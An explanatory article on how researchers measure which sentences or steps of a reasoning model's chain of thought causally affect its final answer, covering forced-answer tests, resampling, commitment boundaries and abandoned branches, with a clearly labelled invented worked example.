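# Which parts of a model's chain of thought contribute to a correct answer

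## Reasoning traces, abandoned branches and what it means for a step to matter

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes between receiving a question and giving its final answer. Developers train reasoning models to write long traces. One of the most studied of these models, DeepSeek-R1, writes its trace between a pair of "think" tags and then gives the user its answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) divides these traces into stages in which the model restates the problem, works through it to an interim answer, reconsiders that answer in one or more further cycles, sometimes at length, and then settles on a final answer. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 traces from a smaller model derived from R1, working on hard competition mathematics. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

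Much of a reasoning trace consists of first readings, failed attempts and checks that the final solution does not use. Reading the trace does not show whether the model needed these steps, so researchers experiment on traces. They mostly use open models because, as *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) points out, many closed models show users only a summary of the trace.

### How a model generates a trace

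A model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Given the question x and the tokens written so far, c₁, …, cₜ₋₁, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program draws the next token, cₜ, from this distribution, P(cₜ | x, c₁, …, cₜ₋₁), and adds it to the text. The model then repeats the computation on the longer text.

Because sampling is random, two runs on one question usually differ. One different word early on changes the input to every later computation, so the runs may end in different answers. Bogdan and colleagues chose ten problems for this variability, and their model solved each one in 25 to 75 per cent of attempts. A model defines a distribution over many possible traces, and any one trace is a single draw from it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that one draw is too little to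 establish what caused an answer.

Researchers estimate a model's chance of success from a given point in its trace by restarting it there many times. The question plus the trace up to that point is called a prefix, and a new completion from the prefix to a final answer is called a continuation, or rollout. The share of continuations that end correctly is the estimate. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, sample 128 continuations for each estimate. A quicker test is to cut the trace off and make the model answer immediately, which produces what is called a forced answer.

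When a model drops a line of reasoning, the words stay in the prefix and remain available to every later computation, so the abandoned attempt could still make the answer better or worse.

### Sentences, steps and branches

A researcher has to decide what counts as a part of a trace before asking what that part does. Bogdan and colleagues use sentences because they consider a sentence more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to combine several pieces of reasoning. According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), most studies use a coarser unit, the step, and put a boundary at every blank line. This rule is easy to apply and repeatable, but *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* notes that R1's line breaks do not consistently match units of thought. Another language model could mark the boundaries instead, but *Reasoning Jury* warns that such boundaries change from one attempt to the next and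 that the model may alter the text while dividing it. Belkhiter and colleagues find that definitions of a step vary with the model, the problem and the purpose of the research. The share of steps that do nothing is therefore hard to compare with the share of sentences that do nothing.

A branch is a line of reasoning, often many steps long. Certain phrases often mark where one branch ends and another begins. *ReTrace* (2025), which presents a tool for visualising traces, lists "Wait" and "Alternatively" as signs of a pause to rethink, and "This approach is a dead end" as a sign of giving up. A model can also use such phrases out of habit, so Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, had a language model find them and keep only those where the reasoning changed direction. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, had a model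 redraw each trace as a graph, with steps as nodes and failed attempts marked by colour. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, built a tree by having a language model identify what each step does, such as deriving a result or opening a hypothesis, and an ordinary program then attach the step to the earlier result it depends on. In their tree, a branch is everything below a hypothesis.

Researchers also label sentences by the function they appear to serve. Bogdan and colleagues use eight functions, which later studies have adopted. The examples below are about finding the area of a circle with a radius of 5 cm.

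| Function | What the sentence does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Problem setup | Restates or parses the question | "I need the area of a circle with radius 5." |
| Plan generation | Decides how to proceed | "I'll use the area formula." |
| Fact retrieval | Recalls a fact, formula or detail | "A circle's area is πr²." |
| Active computation | Calculates or manipulates | "With r = 5, that gives 25π." |
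| Uncertainty management | Expresses doubt, re-evaluates or backtracks | "Wait, is 5 the radius or the diameter?" |
| Result consolidation | Gathers intermediate results | "So the area is 25π, about 78.5 square cm." |
| Self-checking | Verifies earlier work | "5 squared is 25, so 25π holds." |
| Final answer | States the answer | "The answer is 25π." |

In their traces, about a third of the sentences were active computation, a fifth were fact retrieval, and plan generation and uncertainty management made up roughly 15 per cent each. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025), which covers 410,991 sentences from 15 models, instead takes its categories from a theory of how people solve mathematical problems. Both schemes label sentences by their apparent role, so a sentence that looks like a check may have no effect on the answer.

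### Three kinds of abandoned branch

An abandoned branch is a line of reasoning that the model starts and then leaves. It isn't necessarily wrong. Feng and colleagues stress that "failed" in their graphs means only that the model abandoned that line of reasoning within the trace. A trace with no failed steps can still end in a wrong answer.

Some abandoned branches are alternative readings of the question. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reproduces a trace about a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and "half that much" white fibre. The model gets 3 bolts, then checks whether "half that much" could mean half of the total, rejects that reading because the sentence does not support it, and returns to 3, the correct answer.

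*How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) describes a messier case. Grady gives Gage 8 red and 5 blue cubes, and the question adds that Gage "had" 10 red and 12 blue. If those counts describe Gage's cubes after the gift, the total is 22; if they describe the cubes before it, the total is 35. The model settles on 22 several times, then switches to 35, the expected answer, because the first reading would make the gift pointless. But the solution it writes after closing the trace returns to the rejected reading and is wrong.

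In other branches, the model understands the question but tries a method that doesn't work. Bogdan and colleagues analyse a problem about how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that there are five base-16 digits and that each takes four binary digits, which makes 20. This is one too many, because 6 is 110 in binary, so the first 6 needs only three digits. The model then converts the number to decimal, gets 419,430, and uses that to work out that the answer is 19. It finds out why 20 was wrong only later in the trace.

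A model may also abandon a correct line of thought too early, which Wang and colleagues call underthinking. In their main example, the model went through 25 lines of thought over 7,681 tokens and then guessed. The first, 411 tokens long, could have led to the correct answer if the model had continued it.

Telling a premature switch from a justified one requires knowing whether the abandoned line of reasoning could still have succeeded. Li and colleagues used logic puzzles, arithmetic games and planning tasks, where a program can check whether a correct solution is still reachable. Half of the switches that phrases such as "alternatively" would flag as premature abandoned a line that could no longer reach a correct solution. No such program exists for ordinary questions, so Wang and colleagues used two language models to judge whether a line could lead to the answer. The judgements were right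 in about 82 per cent of 90 test cases with known outcomes.

The effect of removing an abandoned branch depends on whether the branch was correct. Removing a misreading or a failed method might stop it from misleading the model, but might also remove a useful warning. If the model dropped a correct line too soon, removing that line takes away the best part of the trace.

### Causal contribution

A step's presence in a correct trace is weak evidence that the answer depended on it. Nor is it enough to compare traces that contain a certain kind of step with traces that do not. As Feng and colleagues point out, harder questions may lead to both more checking and more wrong answers, so checking can go together with failure without causing it. To isolate a step's effect an experimenter has to intervene: change the step, leave everything before it alone, and see what happens to the answer. The step's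 causal contribution is the difference

P(answer | do(step kept)) − P(answer | do(step changed)).

The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality and marks a condition that the experimenter imposes rather than one that happens to occur in the data.

This definition allows quite different experiments. Changing a step may mean deleting it, altering a number in it, or replacing it with a sentence that means something else. Macar and colleagues call a change on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy if it would not have, as with most handwritten insertions. The experimenter also has to decide whether to keep the later text, let the model rewrite it, or force an answer immediately. Experiments can also measure different outcomes. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, distinguish a step's effect on reaching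 the correct answer from its effect on reaching the original trace's answer. These effects can have opposite signs in a trace that ends wrongly, because a step that commits the model to its error makes the original answer more likely and the correct one less likely.

A step is necessary if the model gets the answer wrong without it, and sufficient if it can lead to the correct answer with little help from the rest of the trace. Both are matters of degree. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a step's necessity as the probability that a correct answer becomes wrong when a faulty version replaces the step and the model rewrites what follows. It defines sufficiency for the whole chain of steps, as the probability that supplying the chain turns a wrong answer into a correct one.

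Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, test single steps for both necessity and sufficiency. To test necessity, they slightly alter the numbers in one step and leave the earlier steps intact. To test sufficiency, they alter the numbers in all the earlier steps and compare the model's answers with the step itself intact and altered. The two tests often give different results. For example, a check that repeats a whole calculation is unnecessary as long as the first calculation is intact, but if the first calculation is corrupted, the check may be enough to produce the correct answer. In one of their examples, the model used its intact check and recovered. In another, it did not use an equally correct check and gave the wrong answer.

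A step can also affect the answer through other steps. A plan to convert a number to decimal contains no result, but it leads to the sentences that do. A step's total effect includes these indirect effects, while its direct effect is what remains when the intermediate text stays fixed. Bogdan and colleagues note that rewriting the rest of the trace captures the total effect of one sentence on another. To study direct effects, they block the model's access to a single earlier sentence while it processes the existing text, which puts the model in a condition that never occurs in normal use.

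The hardest complication is overdetermination, where another step would have served the same purpose. A trace may contain two independent arguments for one result, so that removing either changes nothing. The replacement may also not be written yet. Models often write a deleted idea again a few sentences later, which is why Macar and colleagues keep resampling until it no longer reappears. Du and colleagues give the example of a logical expression built from "true" and "false", which a strong model will evaluate correctly from any prefix of the trace. Some step has to work out each part, but adding that step to the trace does not raise the chance of success, because the model was going to write it anyway. Bachmann and colleagues make the same point about a long multiplication that a model needs to do and can do reliably. A step that appears to have no effect may therefore contribute nothing,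 or it may be necessary but certain to be written anyway.

### An invented example: the train doors

The following trace and all its numbers are invented. The question is: a train has 5 cars, each with 3 doors on each side; how many doors does it have? The correct answer is 30, and the model writes:

1. "Each car has 3 doors."
2. "5 × 3 = 15."
3. "Wait, 3 on each side, so 6 per car."
4. "5 × 6 = 30."
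5. "Check: 30 doors over 5 cars is 6 per car, 3 on each side."

Steps 1 and 2 are an abandoned branch in which the model treats 3 as the number of doors per car. Suppose an experimenter stops the model at the start and after each step, and each time measures how often it ends up at 30 when allowed to continue freely and how often it answers 30 when forced to answer immediately.

| Trace so far | Chance if the model continues | Change | Chance if forced to answer | Change |
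|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.60 | | 0.20 | |
| Through step 1 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Through step 2 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Through step 3 | 0.90 | +0.60 | 0.40 | +0.39 |
| Through step 4 | 0.97 | +0.07 | 0.97 | +0.57 |
| Through step 5 | 0.98 | +0.01 | 0.98 | +0.01 |

Step 4 has the largest effect when measured by forced answers, with a gain of 0.57 against 0.39 for step 3. Resampling lets the model continue, and by that measure step 3 matters most by a wide margin, while step 4 adds only 0.07. After step 3, the trace contains the right number of doors per car but not yet the product, so a model that must answer immediately is usually wrong, whereas one that can continue nearly always multiplies correctly. Step 4 is necessary, but almost any continuation would have included it, and step 3 affects the answer mostly through step 4. In the trace about 66666,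 the sentence that turns to decimal conversion likewise sharply raised the chance of success in resampling, but forced answers did not reveal its importance.

Step 5 barely changes either figure, but it could still be useful in other circumstances. If someone changed the 30 in step 4 to 35, the check in step 5 might lead the model to correct it to 30. The check would then be sufficient, even though it had not been necessary.

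Steps 1 and 2, the detour, together cut the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.30. The experimenter then deletes both, keeps step 3, and samples new continuations. These reach the answer 30 with a probability of 0.92, compared with 0.90 when the detour was left in. The detour is therefore removable, even though it lowered the chance of success when the model entered it. After step 2 the model had misread the question and usually failed to correct itself, but the new continuations are sampled with step 3 in place, which already contains the correction.

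Neither the 0.92 nor the 0.60 at the start is the chance of success for a model that never misreads the question. The 0.92 comes from deleting steps 1 and 2 but keeping step 3, which the model wrote in response to the misreading, so its "wait" now has nothing to refer to. The 0.60 averages over all runs, including those that begin with the same mistake. Runs that begin differently must do better than 0.60, but we can't tell from these measurements how much better.

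## Interrupting the trace to see what the model would answer

In the forced-answer test, an experimenter takes a finished trace, keeps the question and the first part of the trace, and deletes the rest. The experimenter then adds the marker that normally closes the trace and the start of an answer, such as "Therefore, the final answer is", which the model must complete without further reasoning. Repeating this after every sentence gives a series of answers, A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the model's answer with no trace and Aₙ is its answer with the whole trace. The forced-answer importance of a sentence is the difference between the answers just before and just after it.

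In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used an early version of the test, which they called early answering, to find out whether a model writes its reasoning after its conclusion is already certain. They prompted an ordinary assistant to think step by step, and its traces averaged only four sentences. In one example, 30 per cent of a population own a television, 24 per cent of those owners have at least four, and the model must choose the share of the whole population that has at least four. In its trace, the model multiplies the two figures and gets 7.2 per cent. If the trace is cut before the multiplication, the model has to pick one of five options from the restated facts.

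The results varied widely between tasks. On three sets of school science questions, the trace changed the model's answer less than 10 per cent of the time. On algebra word problems it did so more than 60 per cent of the time, and when the trace was interrupted before its last two sentences, the model's answer seldom matched its final one. Changing the answer did not necessarily improve it. On a set of logic questions, the trace had the second-largest influence of any task but raised accuracy by only one percentage point, and on a sentence-completion task it lowered accuracy by almost five.

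### Adapting the test to long traces

Reasoning models write far longer traces, and a single forced answer at each point is a noisy measure. Bogdan and colleagues therefore collect 100 forced answers after every sentence and use the KL divergence to measure how much each sentence changes the distribution of answers. This score does not depend on whether the answers are correct, so a sentence that introduces an error can score as high as one that corrects it. Sentences of active computation scored highest.

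*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that many changes in the forced answer do not last. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the answer changed and then changed back within three sentences about three times per trace. The paper filters out these brief changes by accepting a new answer only once it has held for several sentences in a row. With this filter, the average number of changes on numerical questions fell from about seven to fewer than two for Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

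Even a correct forced answer may be unstable. *Settle* (Brown, Fu and Russell, 2026) calls an answer stable when every later forced answer agrees with it. In one example, a question about the angle of a slice in a pie chart, the forced answer after 1,235 tokens was 107 degrees, which is correct. It later changed to 106, and stayed at 107 only from 1,573 tokens onwards. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, 88 per cent of Qwen3-4B's traces reached a stable correct answer early, typically about a fifth of the way through.

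Some researchers no longer force an answer. In their main method, Bogdan and colleagues let the model continue reasoning from each point, as do Du and colleagues in their step-by-step measure. Researchers still force answers because doing so takes little compute and because it addresses a separate question, which is when the model has its answer.

### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the moment at which a model settles. They tested three open models on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. After each sentence i they forced an answer and recorded pᵢ, the probability of the most likely first token of that answer. The effect of the sentence is the gain in this confidence:

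Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest gain in confidence. Every trace has one, even if confidence rises gradually, so the evidence that models settle on an answer suddenly is the size of the jump. In 3,119 traces from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest gain was typically 4.6 times the second-largest. Confidence was mostly close to either its level without a trace or its final level.

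The position of the boundary depended mainly on the model. Google's Gemma 4 usually reached it after 13 to 23 per cent of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 per cent. Words such as "wait" and "but" began sentences about as often after the boundary as before it, so they do not show that the answer is still undecided.

In many traces, the model also became confident of an interim answer before the boundary and then abandoned it. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's traces with such an answer were more than twice as long as those without one. Separate traces for the same question tended to include the same interim answers, which suggests that the question itself makes particular mistakes more likely.

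Scalena and colleagues tested whether the text after the boundary matters by altering numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition. In one condition, they kept only the text up to the boundary and altered numbers in that text. In the other, they kept the whole trace and altered numbers only after the boundary.

| Numbers altered | Answer unchanged when the damage is before the boundary | Answer unchanged when the damage is after it |
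|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 61 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 27 per cent | 72 per cent |

They call the later text epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it, but their results support a weaker claim. The model could still use the intact first part when they damaged the later text, but it had no substitute when they damaged the first part. Altering half of the later numbers also changed the answer in 28 per cent of cases, which could not happen if that text had no effect.

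If the later text is redundant, stopping at the boundary should save tokens with little loss of accuracy. Scalena and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise the boundary from the model's internal activity as it writes. They report traces up to 55 per cent shorter, but that range includes the median saving for Gemma 4 on MATH-500, where the classifier missed the boundary in a quarter of traces. For gpt-oss-20b on the same problems, stopping at the first signal saved 39 per cent of tokens and kept 89 per cent of the full accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26 per cent and kept 98 per cent. On logic puzzles, stopping early saved only 6 per cent of tokens, and accuracy fell from 97 to 86 per cent. The classifier sometimes fired before the boundary, so these losses do not all come from removing the text after it.

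Brown and colleagues got a better trade-off by training the model itself to stop once its answer was stable. After this training, Qwen3-4B used 40 per cent fewer tokens on MATH-500, and its accuracy fell from 95.2 to 94.7 per cent. Cutting every trace off at 4,096 tokens reduced accuracy to 87.7 per cent and still used more tokens on average than the trained model did. A large part of many traces can therefore be cut with little loss of accuracy, as long as the stopping point suits the individual question.

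### What models write after their first answer

Models often state an answer in the trace and carry on, so it is also possible to find interim answers without forcing them. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, had a language model go through each trace line by line and mark every candidate answer, meaning a line that states what the question asks for or leaves only a trivial last step. Human reviewers accepted 94 per cent of the 426 candidates they checked. Kang and colleagues call the text between one candidate and the next a reflection, and sort reflections by what happens to the answer:

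| Answer before | Answer after | Type of reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Confirming |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Confirming |
| Wrong | Correct | Correcting |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | Neither |
| Correct | Wrong | Neither |

Across eight models and five mathematics benchmarks, more than 90 per cent of reflections confirmed an earlier answer, and mostly fewer than 2 per cent corrected an error. The text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8 to 47.8 per cent of all tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

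The 2 per cent figure understates how useful reflection is, because it is a share of reflections, not of questions. If a model corrects its answer once and then confirms the new one nine times, only 10 per cent of its reflections are corrections, even though that one correction determined the final answer. Most first answers were also right, so they needed no correction.

A gain of a few percentage points from the later text can remove a substantial share of the remaining errors, so the share of errors removed is more informative than the gain in points. Kang and colleagues used a detector to stop Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer. Average accuracy was 80.9 per cent, compared with 84.7 per cent when the model finished its trace, so continuing removed about a fifth of the errors. On MATH-500, continuing raised accuracy from 94.4 to 97.4 per cent, removing more than half of the errors.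 Stopping early lost the most percentage points on AIME 2025, where accuracy was 65.0 instead of 70.8 per cent. Some of the errors may have occurred because the detector stopped the model at the wrong line.

Counting from the first candidate answer also misses any checking the model does before it. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, looked at the whole trace and separated rethinks, where the model changes its approach, from rechecks, where it verifies an intermediate result. Between 85 and 95 per cent of rechecks only confirmed what the model already had. The rest can be valuable. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) examined checks that explicitly corrected a step and found that the share of correct steps rose from 64 to 84 per cent. It also found that 20 per cent of the corrected versions contributed to a correct final answer, compared with 5 per cent of the originals.

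The timing of checks is consistent with this. Belkhiter and colleagues found that the correct answer first appeared within the first third of the steps on average. Until then the models mostly built up a solution and rarely verified it, but verification became common afterwards. Some of the later text also consists of new attempts at a problem the model has already solved.

Two groups have removed checks selectively. Long and colleagues suppressed rechecks when similar ones had rarely found an error, which saved up to 20 per cent of tokens at about the same accuracy. They kept rethinks because they considered them crucial for correcting a line of reasoning. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) blocked the word "wait" whenever the model gave it a low probability. This shortened traces by 8 to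 19 per cent, depending on the model, with little change in accuracy. Both methods target the checks least likely to matter, so these results do not show that models could do without checking in general.

### Easy questions and hard questions

On some questions, the model has its answer before it writes anything. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared what DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b would answer at each point with what a reader could tell from the trace. They interrupted the trace to force an answer, trained a probe (a small classifier) to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity, and had another language model judge whether the text so far had settled on an answer.

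On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions that mostly require recall, forced answers and the probe were highly accurate from the start, while the reader could identify the answer only later. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. In one trace about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe's confidence in the answer was above 90 per cent as soon as the question ended. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times.

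On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three measures by contrast began near chance and improved gradually, and for DeepSeek-R1 they rose almost together. The traces on these questions contained information that the model did not have at the start.

In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, backtracking and sudden realisations were about twice as frequent per step when the probe was unsure at some point as when it was confident throughout. On one question about Python, for example, the model first favoured an answer that fits Python 2, then noted that the question specified Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed with the text. But across all the traces, such turns did not consistently come just before or just after a change in the probe's prediction. This fits the finding that "wait" is equally common on both sides of the commitment boundary. A trace with many turns is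 more likely to reflect real uncertainty, but readers cannot tell from the position of a turn whether the model's answer could still change.

Boppana and colleagues conclude that the amount of performative reasoning depends on difficulty, whereas Scalena and colleagues find that the model family matters more. Part of the disagreement may arise because Scalena and colleagues excluded every trace where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, which is where performative reasoning is most likely.

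The mix of questions also affects the averages. Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed in only 32 per cent of queries, and that the model wrote 760 more tokens on average after the last change. But the answer changed in about 2 per cent of queries where the model only had to choose a software tool, and in about 80 per cent of numerical questions. The text after the last change still made up 43 per cent of the trace on numerical questions, and between 32 and 67 per cent on three harder benchmarks.

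In other experiments, models did not settle on an answer early. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), which used chains of only a few steps, fewer than 4 per cent of the eventually correct answers were available after the first step. Accuracy was 14 per cent after the second step, 27 per cent after the third and 56 per cent with the full chain. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) found that forced answers do not always stabilise even when the trace is almost complete, particularly on Olympiad problems.

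### What forced answers miss

As in the train example, forced answers mostly credit the calculation that produces the result, so an early plan scores low if its benefit comes later. This is why computation scores so highly, and why the test missed the turn to decimal conversion in the trace about 66666. The jump at the commitment boundary is ambiguous in the same way. If an answer needs several parts, the sentence that supplies the last one produces the jump, even if the others were just as necessary.

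The same problem affects abandoned branches. A misreading may leave the forced answer wrong but lead the model to a detail it uses later. The test would record no benefit at the time.

Scalena and colleagues point out that demanding an answer also pushes the model to commit to one it might otherwise have reconsidered. Their results concern the answer a model would give if stopped, which it may not have finished thinking about.

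Another weakness of the evidence on later checking is that researchers identify the settled part of a trace by looking back from its end. If a late check overturns a wrong answer, that check becomes the last change of answer, and only the text after it counts as settled. By definition, then, nothing in the settled part changes the forced answer. The length of the settled part is an empirical finding, but it does not show that the model could have predicted that its remaining checks would find nothing.

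A check that confirms the answer on 19 questions may correct it on the twentieth, and the model has to run the check to find out which. A stable answer can also be wrong, and stopping there removes any chance of correcting it. The small loss of accuracy in Brown and colleagues' experiment suggests that a model can learn to predict fairly well when further reasoning will not change its answer. Stopping at the first candidate answer reduced accuracy more, which shows that the appearance of an answer is a poor guide to when to stop.

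## Resampling the rest of the trace from each sentence

Forcing an answer right after a sentence misses any contribution that depends on later steps. Bogdan and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the model write the rest of the trace. For each sentence, they compare two sets of 100 continuations. One set starts just after the sentence, and the other starts just before it, so the model writes a new sentence in its place. If the two sets differ in how often they reach each answer, the sentence had an effect, either directly or through what it led the model to write later. They call sentences with an unusually large effect "thought anchors".

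Bogdan and colleagues took their 20 traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which DeepSeek trained on R1's output. They ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset and chose ten problems that it solved only some of the time, because no sentence can shift the distribution of answers if the model always gives the same one. For each problem, they used one trace that reached the correct answer and one that didn't. They ignored the last part of each trace, where more than 98 per cent of continuations gave the same answer.

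### Comparing the two sets of answers

The score for each sentence is a KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Let P(a) be the share of continuations without the sentence that end in answer a, and Q(a) the share with the sentence. Then

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a)),

where the sum runs over all the answers. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit.

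The invented train trace gives a small case with two answers. Its third step, "Wait, 3 on each side, so 6 per car", raised the chance of the correct answer, 30 doors, from 0.30 to 0.90. Suppose that every other run answers 15. The score of the step is then

0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.90) + 0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.10) = −0.33 + 1.36 = 1.03.

The same calculation for all five steps gives:

| Step | Chance of 30 before | Chance of 30 after | KL divergence |
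|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Each car has 3 doors." | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 2. "5 × 3 = 15." | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 3. "Wait, 3 on each side, so 6 per car." | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| 4. "5 × 6 = 30." | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| 5. "Check: 30 doors over 5 cars…" | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.002 |

As with forced answers, the score does not show whether a step helped or harmed. A step that cut the chance of answering 30 from 0.70 to 0.10 would score 1.03, the same as step 3. Du and colleagues criticise the measure for this reason, and add that a shift from one wrong answer to another can raise the score even if the chance of a correct answer stays the same.

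Bogdan and colleagues call this first version of the score resampling importance. Its weakness is that a model restarted just before a sentence often writes the same thing again, and such runs reveal little about what would happen without the sentence. They therefore discard every continuation whose first sentence means roughly the same as the original. If S is the original sentence, T its replacement, A the final answer with S in place and A′ the final answer without it, counterfactual importance is

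D[ p(A′ | T differs in meaning from S) ‖ p(A) ].

In the train example, suppose 20 of the 100 continuations that start before step 3 begin with the same correction, and 18 of those 20 reach 30. Only 12 of the other 80 do. Excluding the 20 lowers the estimated chance of success without the correction from 0.30 to 0.15 and raises the score of step 3 from 1.03 to 1.55.

Bogdan and colleagues compare meanings with a small model that turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its content. They treat two sentences as different if the similarity of their embeddings is below 0.8, the median for all pairs of original and replacement sentences. This criterion is rough because a threshold at the median classes about half of all replacements as different, whatever they mean, and because two calculations that differ by one digit may have very similar embeddings even though only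 one is right.

### Plans and doubts score above calculations

Plan generation and uncertainty management had higher counterfactual importance on average than fact retrieval and active computation. Forced answers had ranked active computation first.

Both rankings can be right. The sentence that produces a result ranks high when the model is forced to answer, but resampling favors the earlier decision that leads to the result, because once the model has decided what to calculate, it will usually do the calculation in any continuation.

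The replacement sentences support this explanation. When Bogdan and colleagues restarted the model before a plan or an expression of doubt, it often wrote a sentence with a different meaning. It did so less often before a calculation. The model usually replaced doubts with other doubts and calculations with other calculations, but it replaced plans with several kinds of sentence.

Position in the trace probably explains part of the ranking too. Final answers scored lowest and self-checks also scored low, but final answers come near the end and self-checks mostly in the second half, when the model has less room to change course. Problem setup, which comes mostly at the start, scored fairly high.

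The high score for uncertainty management, the category that includes backtracking, does not show that abandoned branches help. A doubt that made the model give up a correct approach would also score high. When a doubt does correct the answer, as step 3 does in the train example, its score depends on the mistake already in the prefix.

### The base-16 problem, sentence by sentence

In the trace about the base-16 number 66666, the most important sentence is also one where the model turns away from a mistake. Bogdan and colleagues tracked the share of continuations that reached the correct answer, 19 bits (binary digits). After first answering 20, the model checks whether every base-16 digit takes four bits, decides that it probably does, and repeats its answer. The share of correct continuations falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12.

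Sentence 12 proposes converting the number or checking whether a leading zero affects the count. The model has not accounted for a leading zero, but the share of correct continuations keeps falling even after this sentence mentions the possibility. The share rises sharply only with sentence 13, which begins "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value of 66666₁₆ in decimal". Sentence 13 has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace, although forced answers at this point are never correct.

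Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13 in other runs:

| Replacement for sentence 13 | Final answer |
|---|---|
| Look at the first digit, 6, which is 0110 in binary | Wrong |
| Convert the number to decimal first | Correct |
| Convert the first few digits to binary | Wrong |
| Think about the conversion process | Wrong |
| Convert the number step by step | Correct |

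The first replacement contains the fact the model needed, since 0110 begins with a zero, but the run still ended in a wrong answer. The second means the same as the original sentence, so the filter should remove it. Each row is a single run and could have gone differently, but Bogdan and Macar write in a blog post about the work that alternatives at this position typically lead to wrong answers.

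After sentence 13, the model calculates that the decimal value lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, which gives 19 bits. It then identifies the conflict with its earlier answer, repeats the whole conversion, and gets the same result. At sentence 66 it suggests that leading zeros might not count, but two sentences later it returns to "5×4=20" without settling which answer is correct. The resampled continuations do not all give 19 until the trace has passed sentence 73.

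The abandoned branch thus affected the trace long after the model had left it. The model's chance of success fell while it was following the branch, and the conflict between 20 and 19 later led it to check a conversion that was already right. This check did not change the final answer, but some continuations from sentences within it must have gone wrong, since the continuations did not all agree until the end. As in the train example, resampling one sentence at a time cannot show whether the model would have done better without the first attempt. That would require a comparison with runs that started with the decimal conversion.

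### How one sentence makes another more likely

The same continuations can show which later sentences an earlier one brings about. Bogdan and colleagues define the importance of a sentence S for a later sentence F as

P(F appears | S kept) − P(F appears | S replaced by something different).

F counts as appearing if the new text contains a sentence whose similarity to F is at least 0.8. A positive value means S makes F more likely, and a negative value means S makes F less likely.

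One example in the paper is a trace that ends in a wrong answer. The question asks how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. The model counts 187 fours and 98 eights, a difference of 89. The correct difference is 90. The model missed one of the 49 fours in the units place.

Stating the difference of 89 added 0.24 to the probability of the next sentence, a remark that this seems large. That remark added 0.32 to the probability of a decision to recheck every step. Much later, a decision to recount the fours in the hundreds place "just to be thorough" added 0.41 to the probability of the sentence stating the final answer, although the hundreds place was already right. Despite the extra checking, the trace ended in a wrong answer, so a sentence can have a large effect on what a model writes without improving the answer.

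Plans are important because they make the steps they describe more likely. A plan to count the fours in the units place, for example, raised by 0.39 the probability of a sentence that starts the count. Other effects were negative. When the model added up its total of 187 fours, the probability of a later recheck of the hundreds place fell by 0.22.

### Ideas that come back after removal

Counterfactual importance requires only that the immediate replacement differs from the original sentence, so it can miss the importance of an idea that returns later. Suppose an experimenter removes "Wait, 3 on each side" from the train trace. The model continues to 15, but then writes "Hold on, the question says on each side" and corrects itself. The answers will be similar with and without the original sentence, so the correction will seem unimportant even though every successful run contains it.

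The repeated resampling that Macar and colleagues use to deal with this has four steps:

1. Restart the model just before the target sentence and sample a continuation.
2. Find the sentence in the continuation that is most similar to the target.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold, cut the trace just before that sentence and sample again from there.
4. Repeat until the idea no longer appears or the procedure reaches a set limit.

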